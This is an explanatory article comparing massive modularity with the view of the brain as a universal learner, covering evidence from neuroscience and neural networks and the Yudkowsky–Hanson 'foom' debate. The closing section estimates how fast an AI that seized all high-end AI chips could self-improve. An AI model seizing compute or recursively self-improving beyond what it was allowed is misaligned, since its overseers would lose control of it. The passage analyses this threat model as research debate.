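# Massive modularity and the brain as a universal learner in debates about AGI and alignment

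## What do the two views of the brain claim, and how did their authors argue for them?

Massive modularity is the thesis that most of the human mind, including reasoning and motivation, consists of mechanisms that natural selection specialised for particular kinds of problem, such as recognising faces, acquiring grammar or choosing a mate. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued for it in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), a long chapter in *The Adapted Mind*. That volume brought evolutionary psychology wide attention, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*. The rival view is that the brain is mostly a general learning system that starts with a way of learning and some innate rewards, and picks up nearly all its skills from experience. Jacob Cannell, who later founded Vast.ai, defended this view in "The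 Brain as a Universal Learning Machine", an essay he published on 24 June 2015, according to the company's *A Decade Later* (2025).

AI researchers cared about this dispute because the human brain was the only working example of general intelligence when it began. Anyone thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) had little else to reason from. Cannell's essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum that grew around the Sequences, the essays on rationality and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. Cannell thought that the picture of the mind in the Sequences came largely from Tooby and Cosmides, along with the psychology of cognitive biases, and that it was wrong.

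Yudkowsky borrowed from the proponents of massive modularity, notably when he argued about whether an AI could be raised like a child. He thought they were closer to the truth than the social scientists they attacked, but had gone slightly too far in the opposite direction. Compared with chimpanzees, humans learn far more tasks that their ancestors never faced, and he thought no number of specialised modules could explain that difference. A view of the brain also does not settle a view of AI by itself, since people who agree about the brain have drawn opposite conclusions about AI.

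### Two meanings of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave psychologists their strict sense of the word "module" in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He had in mind systems such as vision and speech parsing, and he listed features they tend to share, including speed, automatic operation and dedicated neural hardware. He treated encapsulation as the essential feature. An encapsulated system cannot draw on everything the organism knows.

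Visual illusions are the standard example. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) uses a drawing in which a large monster seems to chase a small one down a corridor, though the two figures are the same size on the page. A viewer who has measured them and knows how the illusion works will still see one as bigger, because that knowledge doesn't reach the processes that work out apparent size. Fodor, by contrast, assigned reasoning and problem-solving to "central systems", which can in principle use any belief to assess any other and are therefore not modules in his sense.

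Tooby and Cosmides meant something looser. For them a module is a functionally specialised part, much as the heart and the liver are specialised parts of the body. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban explained that such a module evolved because of its effects on fitness and processes only information in certain formats, but need not be fast, automatic or encapsulated. On this definition, reasoning can be modular too. Cosmides's best-known proposal is a module for detecting cheaters. It processes cases where someone accepts a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it, and passes the result to whatever systems organise a response. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is on her side of the debate, called "module" a misleading metaphor and recommended "specialization" instead, in remarks that the blog Why Evolution Is True published as *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary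 psychology is impossible paper* (2020).

Pietraszewski and Wertz think the confusion comes from describing the mind at different levels, as well as from vocabulary. At the intentional level, there is a "you" who has beliefs and makes decisions. At the functional level, there are only mechanisms with inputs and outputs. (The physical level of neurons lies below both.) They read Fodor's definition of a module, as a part of the mind that the "you" cannot reach, as belonging to the intentional level. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where the "you" is itself the product of many mechanisms and no mechanism has access to everything. So when they said that the mind consists of modules, critics pictured a collection of isolated reflexes with nobody in charge, and reasonably found it absurd. Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that massive modularity is close to a truism at the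 functional level, because natural selection is the only known source of complex biological function, so the mind must consist of evolved functions, their by-products and noise.

They count learning mechanisms among those evolved functions, so even a brain that was one big general learner would satisfy their version of the thesis. That makes it too weak to separate the two camps. Egeland (2024) makes a related complaint in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, pointing out that most participants on both sides were arguing about domain-specificity, or how narrow a range of information a mechanism handles. Whether all our mental mechanisms are narrow is an empirical question that Darwin's theory doesn't settle. Egeland regards it as unresolved, though the 1992 chapter took a side on it.

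### The argument from exploding possibilities

Tooby and Cosmides argued against what they called the Standard Social Science Model, which holds that infants start with a general capacity to learn and culture supplies the content. Defenders of that model thought humans are flexible because they lack built-in structure. Tooby and Cosmides replied that the word "flexible" had two meanings here. A lump of clay is flexible in that it can take any shape, but an animal needs to vary its behaviour in ways that suit its circumstances. The second kind of flexibility is much harder to achieve, because the great majority of possible behaviours would kill the animal within weeks. Something has to guide the variation, and the question is whether a general-purpose mechanism could do that.

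They start by supposing that a person can do only one of 100 things each minute. After *n* minutes there are 100ⁿ possible sequences of action: 10,000 after two minutes, a million after three, a trillion after six, and 10¹²⁰ after an hour. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. No system can work out and compare the consequences of every sequence, so any system that acts sensibly must rule out almost all of them without examining them.

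Learning faces the same problem. Infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of sentences, infinitely many three-dimensional scenes fit a given image on the retina, and a child who hears a new word could attach infinitely many meanings to it. Tooby and Cosmides call these difficulties the frame problem, a term from AI research, and note that linguists, philosophers and perception researchers had each described it under other names.

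They argue that a general method has very little it can use to narrow down the possibilities, and their case depends mostly on this step. A method works by exploiting features that its problems have in common. A frog can catch insects with a simple bug detector in its retina because insects resemble one another in ways that objects in general do not. Let S(D) stand for the set of methods that work across a whole domain D. If D′ is a wider domain that contains D, then S(D′) ⊆ S(D). Any method that works on all objects also works on insects, but many methods that work on insects fail on other objects. As the domain widens, the set of methods that work shrinks or stays the same. A perfectly general problem-solver could use only what holds in every conceivable situation, which is almost nothing.

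Tooby and Cosmides allow that general methods can be useful, such as forming associations, rejecting a claim when something contradicts it, and adjusting after seeing the results of an action. But a mind with specialised methods can have these too, so on their account specialisation adds a great deal without the loss of any general method.

A natural reply is that a general learner could find the specialised methods by trial and error. They give two answers, both relevant to the later question of values.

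- Trial and error needs a standard of success, and the standard differs from task to task. Good depth perception has nothing in common with good mate choice except that both tend to promote reproduction, and an individual cannot observe how much a particular decision contributes to that. Evolution therefore has to supply separate standards, at least one for each recurring task that has its own criterion of success.
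- Some useful relationships are invisible within one lifetime. Their example is the Westermarck effect, in which people who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. Nobody can see the link between sharing a childhood home and the fitness of hypothetical children. Selection could still act on it over thousands of generations, by keeping the designs that happened to respond to the cue.

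So the content must come from the architecture, whose built-in structures they call frames. An object frame, for instance, divides the local world into solid things that move as units and do not pass through each other. A coalition frame, which people apply to a war or a football match, divides people into two teams with opposed goals. On this view, a mind becomes broadly competent by having many such structures, and the chapter lists seventeen modules as a start, including ones for tool use, fear, friendship, child care and learning grammar. The authors, crediting William James, argue that humans are flexible because they have more instincts than other animals.

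AI was one of Tooby and Cosmides's main sources of evidence. They observed that philosophers can leave the details vague, whereas a program either moves the block or fails to. AI researchers had found to their surprise that seeing and handling objects was extremely hard to program, and that even toy tasks with a few blocks required them to build in a good deal of knowledge about the task. General-purpose theories could not yet get a machine to find and pick up soda cans in MIT's AI laboratory. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that only natural selection can give an organism the missing frames that a programmer gives a program.

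They also wrote that every decade or so, some new technology revives the hope of a mind without built-in content. Their examples include wax impressions, telephone switchboards, digital computers, holograms and parallel distributed processing, the 1980s work on neural networks that was also called connectionism. They held that built-in content was logically necessary in any technology, and that researchers were already rediscovering the need for it in connectionist networks.

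### Cannell's universal learning machine

Cannell wrote twenty-three years later, with deep learning on the rise, and called the Tooby and Cosmides picture the evolved modularity hypothesis. He defined his alternative by what a universal learning machine has before it has learned anything:

- a prior, meaning its initial assumptions about which models of the world, or equivalently which programs, are worth considering;
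- an initial utility function, which determines what counts as a good outcome;
- a general learning algorithm.

The machine turns a stream of sensory data into a stream of actions, using a program that it keeps rewriting. At each step it uses the newest observation to update its estimate of which internal programs will score well on the utility function. This approximates a Bayesian update over possible programs, within the machine's limits of time and energy. Cannell contrasted a universal learning machine, which programs itself, with an ordinary computer, which can also compute anything computable but only does what somebody programs it to do.

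He admitted that any amount of innate skill could be built into the prior, so the hypothesis needs a limit on the prior's size. He specified that the prior is tiny, measured in bits, compared with what the machine goes on to learn. He estimated that 99.999 per cent of the information in the adult human mind is learned and cultural.

Cannell argued that the brain is such a machine partly because the genome can hold so little. In an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, the genome can specify each connection. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and the genome has not grown to match. Cannell therefore argued that the genome specifies whole regions of a large brain, and that each region grows by repeating a simple pattern. The primary visual cortex has some 200 million neurons, yet he saw no reason to think that it takes more genetic instructions than any other region. Extra genetic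 code also takes energy to copy, and evolution finds short solutions more easily than long ones. He acknowledged that, on the other side, an animal gains a lot from having useful algorithms ready in advance, and he thought the balance was hard to quantify. He relied more on experiments that rewired animals' senses and on the success of deep learning.

He then assigned jobs to the parts of the brain. The cortex, in his account, is a sheet of broadly similar general-purpose networks. Each becomes visual, auditory or something else according to the data it receives. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that all vertebrates have, direct the traffic. If there are *N* cortical regions there are *N*² possible routes between them, and in Cannell's simplified model the basal ganglia open or close each route by multiplying the signal on it by a gate value. A system that learns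 which routes to open, and in what order, can assemble mental programs for tasks such as counting objects or comparing two sounds. (He was not sure that the real circuit controls every pair of regions in this way.)

The reward circuitry, in which he included the amygdala and related limbic structures, provides the utility function. Infants start with a crude version, which experience refines. For example, babies have basic taste detectors and simple preferences, and years of feedback from digestion and general well-being turn these into adult tastes, which can include a liking for coffee and beer.

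### What exactly is in dispute

Tooby and Cosmides thought that modules can learn, although their view is sometimes caricatured as saying that modules arrive finished. A module for acquiring grammar, for example, has built-in assumptions about what a grammar can look like, but it still has to learn the language spoken around it. Tooby and Cosmides also left room for relatively general mechanisms, which they thought work better when specialised ones have already analysed the situation. They gave the example of imitation, which is more useful to a creature that can already interpret what others are doing.

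Cannell accepted that some of the brain's equipment is innate. His list includes the learning and reward machinery (which he called somewhat complicated), a rough initial layout of the brain, and a small library of simple circuits, enough to give newborns some primitive sensory and motor abilities. He also agreed that learning without good prior assumptions is hopeless in practice. He differed from Tooby and Cosmides over how much a learner must assume and about what. They expected rich assumptions about snakes, kin, faces and cheats, whereas he expected a compact set of choices about wiring and how learning proceeds.

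The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes states the learning view more precisely. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in 2026, he says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its initial outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random initial weights fits the definition, and so does an empty memory. The definition allows a great deal of innate structure, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and when. Even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches would qualify, although Byrnes doubts that the cortex is like that. The definition excludes any patch of cortex that does something useful for the animal before it has learned to.

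Byrnes hypothesises that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, chiefly the cortex, the striatum (the main input structure of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum, but that the brainstem and hypothalamus do not. In *Two subsystems*, the next essay in his series, he calls these two divisions the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem can contain complete evolved behaviours. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run. Innate and learned parts can also produce a behaviour together. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but doesn't specify how to sing one, so a learning algorithm has to find out how by trial and error. People would rightly call the resulting song innate, even though the bird had to learn to produce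 it.

"The brain is modular" can mean two things. The first is that a general learner may form modules as it picks up the structure of its data. OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, for instance, has a neuron that responds to features associated with Spider-Man, though nobody programmed it to. Byrnes argues that the universal learning view is compatible with both the presence and the absence of such learned modules. The second meaning is the evolved modularity view, which holds that the genome builds separate algorithms for intuitive physics, intuitive biology and social relations from the start, each perhaps with some learning inside it. Showing that adults have a specialised face area therefore does not decide between the two views. To do that, one has to ask how the area came to handle faces, and whether it did anything useful with them before it had learned to.

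Motivation is a partly separate matter. Tooby and Cosmides held that no general method can solve motivational problems, and someone who believes in a learned cortex can largely agree by placing the evolved motives in the reward circuitry. Supporters of the learning view differ on how rich that circuitry is. Cannell's essay reduced infants' emotions to a single axis from happy to sad, although he conceded surprise and fear as well when a reader objected. Byrnes gives the brainstem and hypothalamus a much larger repertoire, and says that learning from scratch is fully compatible with a big role for evolved innate behaviour.

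## What does the evidence from brains and neural networks show?

### Rewired ferrets and blind echolocators

Cannell relied heavily on experiments in which a patch of cortex receives signals from a sense it doesn't normally process. If the genome builds the visual cortex as a specialized circuit for vision, another patch should be bad at vision however much visual input it gets. But if the cortex learns from whatever input it receives, that patch should come to work roughly like visual cortex.

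Sharma, Angelucci and Sur tested this in ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). In newborn animals, they cut the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eye grew into the relay, so the auditory cortex developed on visual signals. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in a map where the preferred angles rotate around points called pinwheel centres. The auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets developed such a map, and its cells were as sharply tuned as those in normal visual cortex. But the map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre against 4.5 in three normal ferrets, and the long-range wiring was partway between the visual and auditory patterns.

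The ferrets could use their rewired auditory cortex to see. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up study in which rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. When light reached them through the rewired pathway, they responded to it as light rather than sound, and they lost this ability when the experimenters destroyed the rewired cortex. They could also use the pathway to tell coarse gratings from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

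Blindness provides a natural version of the experiment. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, scanned two blind men who do this and two sighted men who could not echolocate. One of the blind men had lost his sight at 13 months and the other at 14 years. All four listened to outdoor recordings of clicks, some with faint echoes from a tree, a car or a pole and some without. The echoes raised activity in the blind men's primary visual cortex but made no difference to their auditory cortex. In the sighted men they made no difference anywhere. The study included no blind people who could not echolocate, and only two who could, so it cannot separate the effect of echolocating from the effect of being blind. Norman and Thaler (2019), in *Retinotopic-like maps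 of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex*, found that the primary visual cortex of expert echolocators maps the positions of sounds much as a sighted person's maps the positions of things seen, and that the match was closer in better echolocators.

Cannell called this kind of evidence decisive against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex. One reader objected in the comments on his essay that none of these substitutes works as well as the original, and that the original specialised region might still be doing the work if the brain had learned to route the new signals there. Cannell replied that electrodes and scanners had recorded activity in the rewired region itself. The reader also asked why the same functions turn up in the same places in nearly everyone, and why another region doesn't take over when a brain lacks one from birth. Cannell said the layout is regular because of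 where the inputs arrive, since the visual cortex is the part closest to the visual input. He also said that people recover from strokes all the time by relearning what they lost.

Evidence from strokes gives less support to the view that the brain is a universal learner. Makin and Krakauer note that babies who have a stroke around the time of birth, when the cortex should be at its most adaptable, often have lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception because it can shift to the matching areas of the right hemisphere, but those areas also take part in language in healthy people.

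Makin and Krakauer think that neuroscientists have misread much of this literature. They say that a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation that it does not normally perform, and thereby supports some behaviour. They grant that the ferrets' auditory cortex got a new input, but argue that noticing a light takes only generic signal detection, which any primary sensory area can do. (Telling gratings apart asks for more than that, though it still doesn't test whether the animals used their new orientation map.) Their other cases follow the same pattern:

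- In blind people, a region that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds to the feel of them. The input has changed, but the subject matter has not.
- Deaf cats get worse at locating things by sight when experimenters cool an auditory region that normally locates sounds. Cooling their primary auditory cortex has no effect on their vision.
- Children as old as 12 who have had dense cataracts since birth can see something as soon as surgeons remove them, and even fall for some visual illusions. If touch and hearing had taken over the visual cortex, that should not happen.

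All this weakens Cannell's argument less than it might seem to. The ferret researchers suggested that primary sensory areas perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality", and Makin and Krakauer build on that suggestion. It is close to Cannell's claim that the cortex is a sheet of similar general-purpose networks. Makin and Krakauer disagree with him about how far the similarity goes. They hold that a structural blueprint limits what each area can do at every age, and they leave open whether the ferret result would have occurred if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different architecture.

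Language processing in blind people is probably the hardest evidence for the blueprint view to explain. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review studies in which the visual cortex of people blind from birth responds to spoken sentences, and more strongly when the syntax is harder. Its activity also tracks the difficulty of arithmetic. They accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that strengthening existing inputs can explain such selective responses. Makin and Krakauer answer that experiments with complex tasks have too many confounds to establish this for the primary visual cortex. Xiao and colleagues also report that the visual areas keep their map-like pattern of connections even in people born without eyes, which favours the blueprint view.

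The blueprint view predicts that training should change sighted and blind brains in similar ways, because both have the same latent connections. *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults* (Norman, Hartley and Thaler, 2024) describes a ten-week course that taught 12 blind and 14 sighted people to echolocate. The response to echoes in the primary visual cortex rose by similar amounts in both groups. The effect was weak, though, as only 15 of the 26 people showed a rise on the left side and 16 on the right, and those who improved most at echolocation did not show larger rises. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) reports on three adults followed for up to five years after they lost an arm. The brain's map of the missing hand remained stable, which is good evidence against wholesale takeover in adults.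 This does little to weaken Cannell's theory, which is mainly about how the map forms, because a learned map may also be hard to change.

So these experiments count against evolved modularity as Cannell defined it, with complex task-specific circuitry built into each sensory region. They don't show that every piece of cortex can learn any task, and they provide little evidence about the modules Tooby and Cosmides cared most about, those for reasoning and motivation.

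### Faces

Face recognition is a good candidate for an evolved module. Faces matter to social primates, and the cortical regions that respond most strongly to them, called face patches, are in much the same places in every individual. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether face patches develop in monkeys that have never seen a face. They hand-reared three macaques and played with them several times a day, always wearing welding masks. Normal macaques have no face patches at birth and develop four or five over roughly their first six months. The three deprived monkeys had weak face patches or none, but their regions for hands, bodies and scenes developed in the usual places.

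Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys are born with a map of the visual field but no template for faces. Young monkeys look directly at whatever matters to them, so faces keep falling on the same part of the map, and that part comes to specialise in faces. The face-deprived monkeys did not prefer looking at faces, which suggests that even the interest in faces is learned. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the same research group, adds that these monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys had begun to see faces. There may therefore be a critical period for learning faces.

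The review *Face processing in animal models* describes other monkeys, Japanese macaques, that saw no faces for several months but still preferred both monkey and human faces once they saw some. Their preference then narrowed to whichever species they met. This could fit with the missing face patches if, in line with Byrnes's division of the brain, a crude innate detector in the brainstem turns the eyes towards faces and the cortex learns the rest. But then the macaques whose carers wore welding masks should have shown the preference too, and they didn't.

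A face region can develop without sight. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained adults blind from birth to recognise faces from sounds that encoded the images. After training, their fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face area, responded more strongly to the trained faces than to other objects. Something other than vision must therefore make that area suitable for faces, plausibly its connections to the rest of the brain. But these people had practised on faces, so the result doesn't show that a face region can develop without experience of them.

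Brain imaging of babies has lowered the age at which specialisation is known to appear. O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, got usable scans from 101 awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from twelve categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts. Activity in the high-level visual cortex already grouped the pictures by category and separated animate things from inanimate ones, a distinction that babies' looking behaviour does not reveal until about ten months. The researchers left out faces because earlier infant studies had already found face-selective regions. By two months, though, babies have had time to learn from what they see. Their responses matched a neural network trained on images better than an untrained one, so the features involved are at least learnable. O’Doherty and colleagues leave open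 whether babies learn them that fast or start with some of the structure.

Artificial networks show that the existence of a face module proves little about its origin. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two, though nobody had built in the division. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed all faces from a network's training images, and face-selective units still formed, though they were less selective. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units even in networks with random weights. A brain region could therefore respond selectively to faces on the first day of life without any gene for faces.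 These networks are loose models of a brain, though, since the network trained without faces developed face selectivity more readily than macaques raised without seeing any.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked Cannell when such a universal learner evolved. Cannell described the basal ganglia as common to all vertebrates, and other mammals have the same basic brain plan as humans. Yet a reader of Cannell's essay pointed out that the young of many mammals can do complicated things straight after birth. If the universal learner is as old as the shared brain plan, evolution has had a very long time to add innate skills to it. If it is recent and unique to humans, proponents of the learning view need to explain what changed. They can attribute the newborns' skills to the brainstem, but then they have to accept a good deal of evolved machinery there.

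### What fits in the genome

The argument from the size of the genome is that it is too small to specify every connection in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. A real wiring list would need even more space, because it would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each synapse, which takes about 36 bits for one neuron among 86 billion. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with wiring the brain. Yudkowsky has used a figure of 7.5 megabytes for the part that does.

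The genome therefore cannot list the connections one by one, but it can contain rules that generate them. For example, a short rule that connects neighbouring cells in one area to neighbouring cells in the next produces an orderly map however many cells there are. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this point in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), where he called the limit the genomic bottleneck. He started from the same numbers as Cannell but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Because animals can do so much so soon after birth, he thinks most of their behaviour comes from evolved wiring, which the genome has to encode as compact rules.

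Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested this in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network as the "genome" to generate the connection strengths of a network with orders of magnitude more parameters. The large network could come close to the performance of a fully trained one before doing any learning of its own.

Modules may not require much information either. If each of the seventeen on Tooby and Cosmides's starting list took 100 kilobytes (a guess to show the scale), the total would be 1.7 megabytes. Even if Cannell's estimate that 99.999 per cent of the information in an adult mind is learned is about right, it settles very little, because the amount of information doesn't measure its influence. For example, a few kilobytes of reward circuitry can determine what a person learns about over a lifetime.

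### The card task

The best-known experimental evidence for an evolved reasoning module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, red and blue. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an even number on one side is red on the other. The answer is the 8 and the blue card, because only an even number paired with a colour other than red breaks the rule. Most people get this wrong. But when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, nearly everybody sees that they must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

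Cosmides tried to rule out familiarity as the explanation in *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989). She invented a tribe with the rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. When the story presented cassava as a benefit reserved for tattooed men, roughly three-quarters of her subjects chose the right cards, compared with a quarter or fewer for unfamiliar rules that only described something. When she swapped the two halves of the rule, logic called for different cards, but most people still picked the ones that would expose a cheat. She concluded that people have an evolved mechanism that detects cheats without applying formal logic.

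Byrnes has a more deflationary explanation. He thinks most people have no deep grasp of "if–then" and get by on rules of thumb that work in ordinary situations. The drinking rule makes sense as a story, so a listener can guess it before the speaker has finished. Cosmides and Tooby's comparison rules, such as "If a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway", involve familiar things, but nobody could guess them. Byrnes predicts that people would do just as well with a rule against touching a hot stove, which has nothing to do with cheating. The cassava rule only partly counts against his explanation, since Cosmides's story explained why the tribe had it.

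The stove test would not settle the matter, however, because Cosmides and Tooby's side already knew that people reason well about precautions against danger and had proposed a separate mechanism for it. In 2002 Stone, Cosmides and colleagues reported on a man with brain damage who reasoned well about precaution rules and much worse about social exchange. Brain damage in an adult can evidently impair one ability much more than the other, but it could do the same if the modules were learned.

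Language models are a useful comparison because they have no evolved cheater detector. A participant in the online discussion where Byrnes made his suggestion gave the card task to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. It failed the abstract version ten times out of ten and passed the hot-stove version nine times out of ten, though the stove version asked outright whether anyone had a hand on a hot stove, which revealed much of the logic. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested models more systematically in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) and found that models, like people, do better on the card task when the rule is realistic. So a system can show the effect without a built-in module for it. This weakens Cosmides's inference but doesn't refute it, because the models learned from text that people wrote, and if people do have a cheater detector,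 that text contains traces of it.

### Does modern AI refute the 1992 argument?

Tooby and Cosmides's claim that built-in content is logically necessary in any technology now looks wrong. A large language model's parameters start out as random numbers. Its designers choose an architecture, a learning rule and one measure of success, how well the model predicts the next word. They later train it further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, but they don't give it an object frame or a grammar module. Models built this way write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

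A general learner can therefore find specialised methods for itself, despite the combinatorial explosion. Tooby and Cosmides thought it couldn't, because they believed each task needs its own standard of success. But predicting text is a single standard that rewards a very wide range of skills. For example, following a proof makes it easier to guess the next line.

ARC-AGI tests the point fairly directly. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the original version in 2019 around "core knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, goals, number and geometry that some developmental psychologists believe to be innate. The tasks are new to the solver and need little other knowledge. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with interactive environments. People could solve all of them, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra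 had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A learner can evidently acquire whatever core knowledge these tasks require, or a working substitute for it.

A defender of Tooby and Cosmides can reply that language models got the content from text written by people, who have the frames. The Westermarck effect was supposed to be impossible for any individual to learn, but a language model can read about it. Language models also train on far more words than a child encounters. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets no more than about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion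 tokens (words or pieces of words), some 150,000 times as many.

This is a good reply, but it defends a weaker claim than the one from 1992, namely that a creature with only a child's data needs built-in content. Whether that is true depends on the amount of data, so success with 15 trillion tokens can't settle it, but experiments with much smaller and more childlike data can. O'Doherty and colleagues point to one line of work in which a machine can learn which words go with which things from video taken from an infant's point of view. That is a small part of what a young child knows, and the work doesn't yet show where the child's motives come from.

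## What does each view imply for how AGI arrives and how fast?

Each view of the brain seems to suggest how AGI would arrive, but the people who argued about this most did not divide by their view of the brain. If human intelligence comes from a large collection of evolved mechanisms, AI researchers would presumably have to build a counterpart to each one, and AGI would arrive slowly and in pieces. If it comes from one general learning algorithm, somebody might find that algorithm, run it on enough hardware and get AGI quite suddenly. Cannell and Byrnes both think the cortex learns nearly everything it does, but Cannell considers a sudden leap to superintelligence unlikely and Byrnes expects one.

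### Architecture or content

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how AGI would arrive on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008, and debated it in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected "foom", his term for a jump in one AI's abilities over weeks or hours rather than years, mainly through self-improvement. Hanson expected many teams to advance together, with none getting far enough ahead to take over the world.

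In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson thought the disagreement depended on how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture means how a mind is organised to think about any topic, as distinct from content, which is what it knows about particular topics. If some very large architectural insights remain, a team that finds one could build an AI that looks for the next more efficiently than all the other teams combined. The AI would rebuild itself around each new insight, and within weeks it would be learning faster than the rest of the world. If the remaining insights are small and numerous, no team gets such a lead. Fast chips and editable code don't count as insights here, because every team has them.

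The gap between humans and chimpanzees was probably Yudkowsky's best evidence for large insights. The two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet humans dominate chimpanzees completely and no chimpanzee can do science. Hanson replied that humans came to dominate through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but he argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough language, and enough use for what it learns, for discoveries to accumulate. On his account, crossing that threshold explains human dominance without any big change in the design of the brain.

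Yudkowsky also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests some general quality of thinking that a designer could increase. Hanson replied that clever people may marry each other and pass several separate advantages to their children, or that each person's abilities may all depend on some shared resource in brain chemistry. Yudkowsky also took the many known human reasoning errors as a sign that much better designs are possible. Hanson disagreed, arguing that any mind has to balance accuracy against speed and use of resources, and he doubted that biases hurt people much in their actual choices.

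Hanson's positive case came mostly from the history of innovation. Most of the value in technology comes from many small improvements, and he saw no reason for intelligence, which covers nearly every mental task, to be an exception. The inventors of farming and industry didn't quickly take over the world either. He also cited Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, an early AI program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat had concluded from it that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and that better architecture would not fix this.

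Hanson's reply about culture is good, but it makes a fast rise easier to believe, which he may not have wanted. If humans outdo chimpanzees because they can absorb what others have learned, an AI that can absorb human culture gets the same advantage, and a language model takes in a large share of the world's writing within months. This doesn't make it easier to believe that the rise would be local to one team, since every team can train on much the same text.

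### Cannell sides with Hanson, up to a point

Cannell wrote in 2015 that recent evidence favoured Hanson's view. Deep learning had overtaken hand-designed systems in vision and speech recognition by running simple learning algorithms on more data and faster chips. If the brain also works this way, most of an adult's abilities are learned, and AGI could arrive without a series of architectural breakthroughs.

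Even so, Cannell thought AGI might be near and could appear suddenly. An untrained learner can do almost nothing, so a good design may look unimpressive until somebody trains a large version of it. He observed that one graphics chip could already train a network with about 10 billion connections. A reader calculated that matching the brain's 150 trillion would take about 15,000 chips, before allowing for trial and error.

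Another reader was surprised to see Cannell cite Hanson in support, since Hanson's view had seemed closer to evolved modularity. The surprise is partly justified, because Hanson had praised Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. A machine that needs so much explicit knowledge to get started is more like the mind Tooby and Cosmides described than Cannell's nearly empty learner. The claim that content matters more than architecture could hold whether the content comes from evolution, programmers or data.

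In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell called fast foom "possible but unlikely". To leap far ahead within days, an AI would need either far more computing power or far more efficient software, and he doubted that it could get either.

Cannell's hardware argument rests on a rough calculation. He put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million, so an AI that seized all of them could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times as many as the last. On the upper estimate, the AI could not get even one level beyond humans in a week. On the lower, he thought it might manage three, though two seems more likely on his own figures. The AI would also need a much better design than its rivals and a way to train efficiently across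 scattered data centres. The stock of chips has since grown well past a million, which raises the limit.

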